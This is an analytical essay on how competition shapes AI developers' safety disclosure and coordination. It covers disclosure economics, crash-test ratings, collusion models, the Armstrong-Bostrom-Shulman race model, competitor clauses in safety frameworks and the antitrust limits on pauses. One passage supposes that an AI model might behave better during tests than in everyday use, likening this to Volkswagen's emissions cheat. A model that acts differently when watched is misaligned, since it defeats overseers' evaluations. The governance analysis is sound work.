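According to the unravelling argument, buyers treat silence as bad news, so nearly every seller will disclose, whether there are three sellers or thirty. In practice, having more rivals may make a seller less willing to disclose. In *Competition and Disclosure Incentives* (2005), Ginger Jin studied American health maintenance organisations, insurers that provide care through their own networks of doctors. They could volunteer to have an outside body assess their quality of care and publish the results, but many didn't. Those that did seemed to use the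 assessment to stand out from their rivals, and disclosure was less common in highly competitive markets. Markets with many insurers may differ in other ways, so competition may not be the only cause.

Oliver Board's *Competition and Disclosure* (2009) gives a theoretical reason why competition can discourage disclosure. If two sellers prove that their products are almost equally good, buyers will choose mainly on price, and both sellers will have to charge less. The seller with the slightly worse product may earn more if buyers think its product is much worse, because the seller can then serve people who want something cheap without starting a price war.

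A standard model of two sellers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that quality costs nothing to produce and that buyers differ in how much they will pay for it. If buyers believe that the better product has quality *H* and the other has quality *L*, the profit of the lower-quality seller is proportional to

*H* × *L* × (*H* − *L*) ÷ (4*H* − *L*)²

With *H* at 90, this comes to 0.92 if *L* is 80 and 1.87 if *L* is 50. A seller whose true quality is 80 would therefore earn about twice as much by staying silent, if silence led buyers to expect 50.

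Board's argument doesn't seem to describe how AI developers treat capability, since they readily publish benchmark scores within a few points of a rival's. It could apply to safety only if customers paid substantially more for a safer model, and there is little sign that they do. Fear of lawsuits and the wish to protect trade secrets are more likely reasons for developers' silence. But neither study supports the hope that having more developers would by itself make the industry more open. Board's analysis also suggests that mandatory disclosure can benefit buyers at sellers' expense.

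### What crash tests have that AI ratings lack

Car safety is probably the strongest example of outsiders influencing a concentrated industry. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, generally buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the ratings, so a manufacturer can't prevent a bad result by declining to take part. For some established tests the institute also accepts manufacturers' own data, but it can check that data by running its own crash tests.

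In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which a car's driver-side front corner hits a rigid barrier. Many models did badly, and manufacturers redesigned them. In 2016 the institute crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side. All seven had its top rating for the driver's side, but only one would have earned that rating for the passenger's side. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that the institute tested. The institute then began to rate passenger-side protection as well.

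These results show that manufacturers will respond to a public rating even when there are only a few of them, but they may improve only what it covers. The institute found the gap because it could obtain the cars and change the test without anyone's permission. AI testers can do something similar by giving a public model new questions, as OpenAI did with its own model when it rebuilt ExploitBench.

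AI raters lack several of the conditions that make crash tests effective.

| Condition | Crash tests | AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the product | The institute can buy any car on sale | Testers can buy access to a public model, but a closed model stays under the developer's control |
| Relevance of the test | It measures likely injury in a particular kind of crash | Many ratings measure capability, openness or written policies instead of harm |
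| Who suffers if the product is unsafe | Often the buyer or the buyer's passengers | Often people who have never used the model |
| Who funds the rater | Insurers, which pay less when fewer people are hurt | Grantmakers, investors and sometimes the developers themselves |

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to improve their ratings because buyers face the danger themselves. Insurers also have a direct financial interest in tests that predict injuries. AI has no comparable group of funders that would pay for most of the harm from a dangerous model and could save money by preventing it.

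The closest equivalent to a purchased car is an open-weight model that a tester has downloaded. The developer can't alter that copy, withdraw it or see what the tester does with it. But open models have trailed closed ones by about four months in 2026, so testers generally have this independence only for models somewhat behind the best.

The developer of a closed model can update it during a study, block the tester's account or refuse certain requests. Testers may also need financial help or special permission for demanding work. Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 companies disclosed that they gave outside researchers credits to use their models. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they provided specialised access and how many people received it. Outsiders cannot buy access to a model that a developer uses only internally, even if it is dangerous.

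Ratings of whole companies depend even more on cooperation. If a company refuses to answer a survey, the rater has only public evidence and often can't tell whether the company has bad practices or is just secretive. The insurers' institute avoids this problem because it can test cars itself.

Having the product isn't always enough to check its maker's claims either. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Outsiders who suspect that an AI model behaves better during tests would need similar evidence from its everyday use, but developers hold most records of that use.

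## What happens when a few rivals watch each other's reports?

Rating bodies publish comparisons for customers, journalists and governments, but AI developers read them too. Seeing what their rivals do may help developers keep to a common safety standard. But a developer might also cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind, or lower its standards to match the laxest company.

### How a few firms hold a common line

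In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler asked how a small group of firms could keep prices high without a binding contract. Each firm gains by secretly offering discounts, so the arrangement lasts only if the others find out soon enough to retaliate. Stigler pointed out that buyers who publish the bids they receive, as governments often do, make secret discounts harder and so help the sellers. The firms may not need to talk to each other. According to OECD (1999), firms in a market with few sellers know that rivals will react to their actions, and this gives them a strong incentive to cooperate instead of competing hard.

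Edward Green and Robert Porter studied firms with poorer information in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms see the market price but not how much their rivals produce, so they can't tell whether the price fell because someone cheated or because demand was weak. If the price falls far enough, they all compete hard for a while before cooperating again. This threat stops firms from cheating, but weak demand will sometimes start a price war when nobody has cheated.

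Denmark accidentally tested these ideas in its concrete market. Producers published list prices but gave customers large confidential discounts. The competition authority thought buyers would get better deals if they knew what others paid, so in October 1993 it decided to publish the actual prices of two grades of concrete at 18 plants. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for these grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%. Different firms' prices around Aarhus also moved closer together.

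Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete producers still made less than in 1991 and had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and the price of cement fell. Concrete prices also rose most in Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the local competition, and much less in Copenhagen, where they covered only half the plants.

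This evidence is weaker than an experiment would give, because there were no published transaction prices from before the intervention and no similar market where the authority published nothing. Firms may also have moved some of their discounts to other grades of concrete. But publication is the most convincing explanation of the increase, and the authority gave up the scheme in 1996.

### Applying the same logic to safety

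For safety, the public may want rivals to hold a common line. Suppose each developer earns 10 per quarter while all of them keep a costly safety standard. A developer that secretly breaks it earns 16 until the others notice. They then abandon the standard too, and everyone earns 4 from then on. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit next quarter, and let *k* be the number of quarters before the others notice. Keeping the standard is the better choice if

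10 ≥ 16 × (1 − δ^*k*) + 4 × δ^*k*

This simplifies to δ^*k* ≥ 0.5. δ has to be at least 0.5 if rivals notice within one quarter and at least 0.84 if they take four, so a company would have to be much more patient to keep the standard when rivals are slow to notice.

A company that discounted future profits only for interest, at 10% a year, would have a δ of about 0.98 and would keep the standard in both cases. But an AI developer must also consider that the arrangement might end for other reasons, such as a new competitor ignoring it. If the chance of this is 20% per quarter, δ falls to about 0.78, and the standard survives only if rivals notice a breach within about eight months.

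The seven months between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index would be barely short enough, even if the index caught every breach. Rivals would quickly notice if a company weakened its published framework, but a company that secretly skipped some of its internal tests might never be caught.

False alarms matter too, as Green and Porter's model suggests. If a monitor wrongly accused someone of a breach in 5% of quarters, and the others responded by abandoning the standard, the standard would have a 19% chance of collapsing within a year without any real breach. Developers would therefore need a way to dispute a finding before anyone retaliated. Retaliation would also harm outsiders, who face more risk when a safety standard breaks down, whereas customers get lower prices when a cartel does.

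Companies can also use shared information to keep their common standard too low. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for colluding with Daimler on diesel exhaust cleaning. The companies had held technical meetings, exchanged sensitive information, and agreed not to compete by cleaning emissions better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree to publish nothing beyond the legal minimum.

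### Racing when developers know who is ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a different danger, a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for weaker capability by taking less care. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

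The model also includes enmity, *e*. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, while at *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins. For *n* teams, the table shows the winner's safety level (at most 1) when no team can gain by changing its own level. The last two columns apply the formulas to two teams.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | Chance of disaster (*e* = 0.5, μ = 1) |
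|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | μ ÷ (*ne*) | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | *c* ÷ (*ne* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | Lead over the second team ÷ *e* | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that information makes the race more dangerous. In both examples, the teams are safest when they know nothing. If a team doesn't know where it stands, cutting corners on safety may gain it nothing, because it might have won anyway. But if two teams know they are almost level, each knows that cutting corners could decide the race.

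But real developers already have a good idea of how capable their own models are. For them, the difference between the last two rows shows the effect of publishing a ranking. The chance of disaster rises from 33% to 42% in one example and falls from 56% to 42% in the other. It can fall because a team that learns it is well ahead can be more careful.

The model also makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice the lead changes every few weeks, developers get many more chances, and an AI system in fifth place could still do serious harm. Teams in the model can't respond to a rival's safety level over time, which rules out the kind of cooperation that Stigler described. The model is therefore a reason for caution about publishing who is ahead, but it offers little guidance on whether to publish developers' safety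 practices.

Rankings of released models probably add little to the danger, because any developer can test a rival's public model. Reports on unreleased models could matter more. METR's finding that Anthropic's internal progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 gave competitors information they couldn't have measured themselves. Some may have hurried in response, but nobody seems to have published evidence of this. A rating body could look for signs of this by recording how long each developer tests a model before release, and whether that time shrinks after a rival pulls ahead. None of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index covers testing time.

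### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Several developers refer to their rivals' behaviour in their safety frameworks. A competitor clause lets a developer relax a commitment because of what its rivals do. The table also includes related terms under which a developer measures a model's risk against what is already available.

| Framework | What the company looks at | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
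| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether another developer has released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | How much risk its model adds compared with competitors' models | A small increase may help to justify a release |
| Meta | Whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | A model may stay below the threshold if others already offer the same help |
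| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Whether competitors lack equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Whether it has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic commits to delay a model only in these cases |

When OpenAI introduced the current version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it attached conditions to the clause that lets it relax requirements. Before relaxing one, it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism at the time.

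The clause may not last in this form. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the whole framework in August and had introduced new monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs. A rival that skipped such monitoring could spend the money on a better model or lower prices.

Anthropic used to promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, although version 2.2 let it lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. In February 2026, it replaced the promise with three commitments. In the July version, Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a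 strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall standard, delaying if necessary. If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it, though this may not involve a delay.

These commitments don't oblige Anthropic to delay if it is roughly level with its rivals and one of them is careless. That may well be the situation for the next few years, since the leading developers are only months apart. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but outsiders can't hold it to a pause it hasn't committed to.

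### The case for and against these clauses

Anthropic argues that a careful company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose influence and the ability to do useful safety research. The company admits that this situation hasn't yet arisen, so it changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do.

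The old policy may also have discouraged honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, explains that declaring a model dangerous could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic a reason to decide that its models had not crossed the threshold. In a related argument for flexibility, cited by Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

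Stelling and colleagues accept that developers may need some way to coordinate, but they worry about these clauses, and a simple example shows why. If two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts 10% more risk than the other's latest model, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, although neither developer ever exceeds its rival's risk by more than 10%. OpenAI's conditions would prevent this particular escalation if it applied them strictly, because its safeguards would have to stay above the rival's, but those safeguards could still fall most of the way to the rival's level.

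The AI Safety Index's expert panel was harsher. One reviewer told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also said that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks and that Meta had backslid on its own. They thought these conditions encouraged a race to the bottom. The frameworks' wording supports the panel's claim that the promises weakened, but not its stronger claim that one company's retreat caused the others'. OpenAI adopted its clause ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

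The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thinks Anthropic has more or less given up on hard commitments, but credits it for saying so openly. That credit is fair because a company that would abandon a promise under pressure misleads people by keeping it on paper, and competitors may even rely on the promise.

### Why the clauses need accurate comparisons

Competitor clauses give outside raters a role they didn't have when each company promised to meet its own fixed standard. To know whether Anthropic's commitments apply, someone has to find out how capable its rivals' unreleased models are and how well those rivals control them. Anthropic says it often won't have enough information to tell and will have to use its judgement.

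Anthropic's commitments require clear or strong evidence, so uncertainty tends to release it from them. Suppose it has four relevant competitors, all of them careful, and each has an 80% chance of being able to prove it. If these chances are independent, the probability that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. More than half the time, then, Anthropic would have no duty to match its rivals' standard, even though all four were careful. If better outside checks raised each company's chance to 95%, the probability that all four succeed would rise to 81%.

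OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets the company relax its requirements when it confirms that a rival's safeguards are weak, so a false report of a rival's weakness could lead to lower standards at OpenAI too. Accurate reports would prevent that mistake, but they would also justify relaxing the rules whenever a rival really was careless. Better comparison can't make the industry safer by itself if companies' own policies let them lower their standards when a rival's are low.

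A public score is also a poor substitute for the evidence these clauses require. SaferAI's researchers can show that a framework lacks a pause commitment, but not whether a competitor's monitoring works. Embedded evaluators could come closer to providing that evidence, especially METR, which has access at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But METR may not be able to tell one company what it learned at the other.

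### Calls for a common pace

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that all these calls were heavily conditional. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on identical and verifiable terms, and no company promised to go first. The proposals also did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

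In September, OpenAI called for international standards on the evidence and safeguards expected of developers. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company hoped these standards would help solve collective action problems. At the start of December, OpenAI made a more specific proposal, which InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes as an agreement among developers to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* adds that OpenAI would rather do without superintelligence than risk losing human control, and wants other leading developers to adopt the same principle.

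OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. This would be hard to enforce. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A developer could appear to stay below a limit by choosing a convenient text or way of counting. An independent body would at least have to run the same test on every company's models, including unreleased ones.

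Developers have sometimes slowed down without an agreement. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in the autumn. It says this hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, nearly as long as a typical capability lead lasts. A company that cared only about the next few months of profit would probably have done neither. But OpenAI's pause followed a series of security incidents, so it may also have been protecting itself from lawsuits and further accidents.

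### The antitrust problem

An agreement to slow down could be illegal under American law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise not to train or release models for six months would restrict what the companies offer customers. Good intentions might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

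Some cooperation on safety can still be lawful. Companies in many industries write technical standards together, and an agreement on how to test for dangerous capabilities would be much easier to defend than one on release dates. A company can also decide to pause on its own. And developers can jointly ask a government to set limits, since American law generally protects joint lobbying. Dario Amodei also turned to government, proposing legislation on the pace of development a few hours before OpenAI published its proposals. OpenAI left open how its limits would be enforced and what role governments might have.

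Besides the legal risk, there is reason for suspicion because the companies calling for a common pace already lead the market. A slowdown could protect them from newcomers or let them spend less on competing with one another. Another Business Today story was headlined "AI safety or market control?" OpenAI says it wants to preserve competition, and that common standards would stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones. Both effects could occur at once, since a rule that required expensive monitoring might make the leaders safer while keeping smaller companies out.

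To enforce an agreement to slow down for safety, rivals would need recent information about individual companies. Competition authorities tend to worry most about this kind of information because it makes it easiest for rivals to keep prices high. An independent body could reduce this conflict by inspecting each developer and publishing only whether it had met the safety standard. Rivals could then respond to a broken safety promise without seeing each other's planned release dates, prices or computing budgets, which could help them avoid competing for customers.
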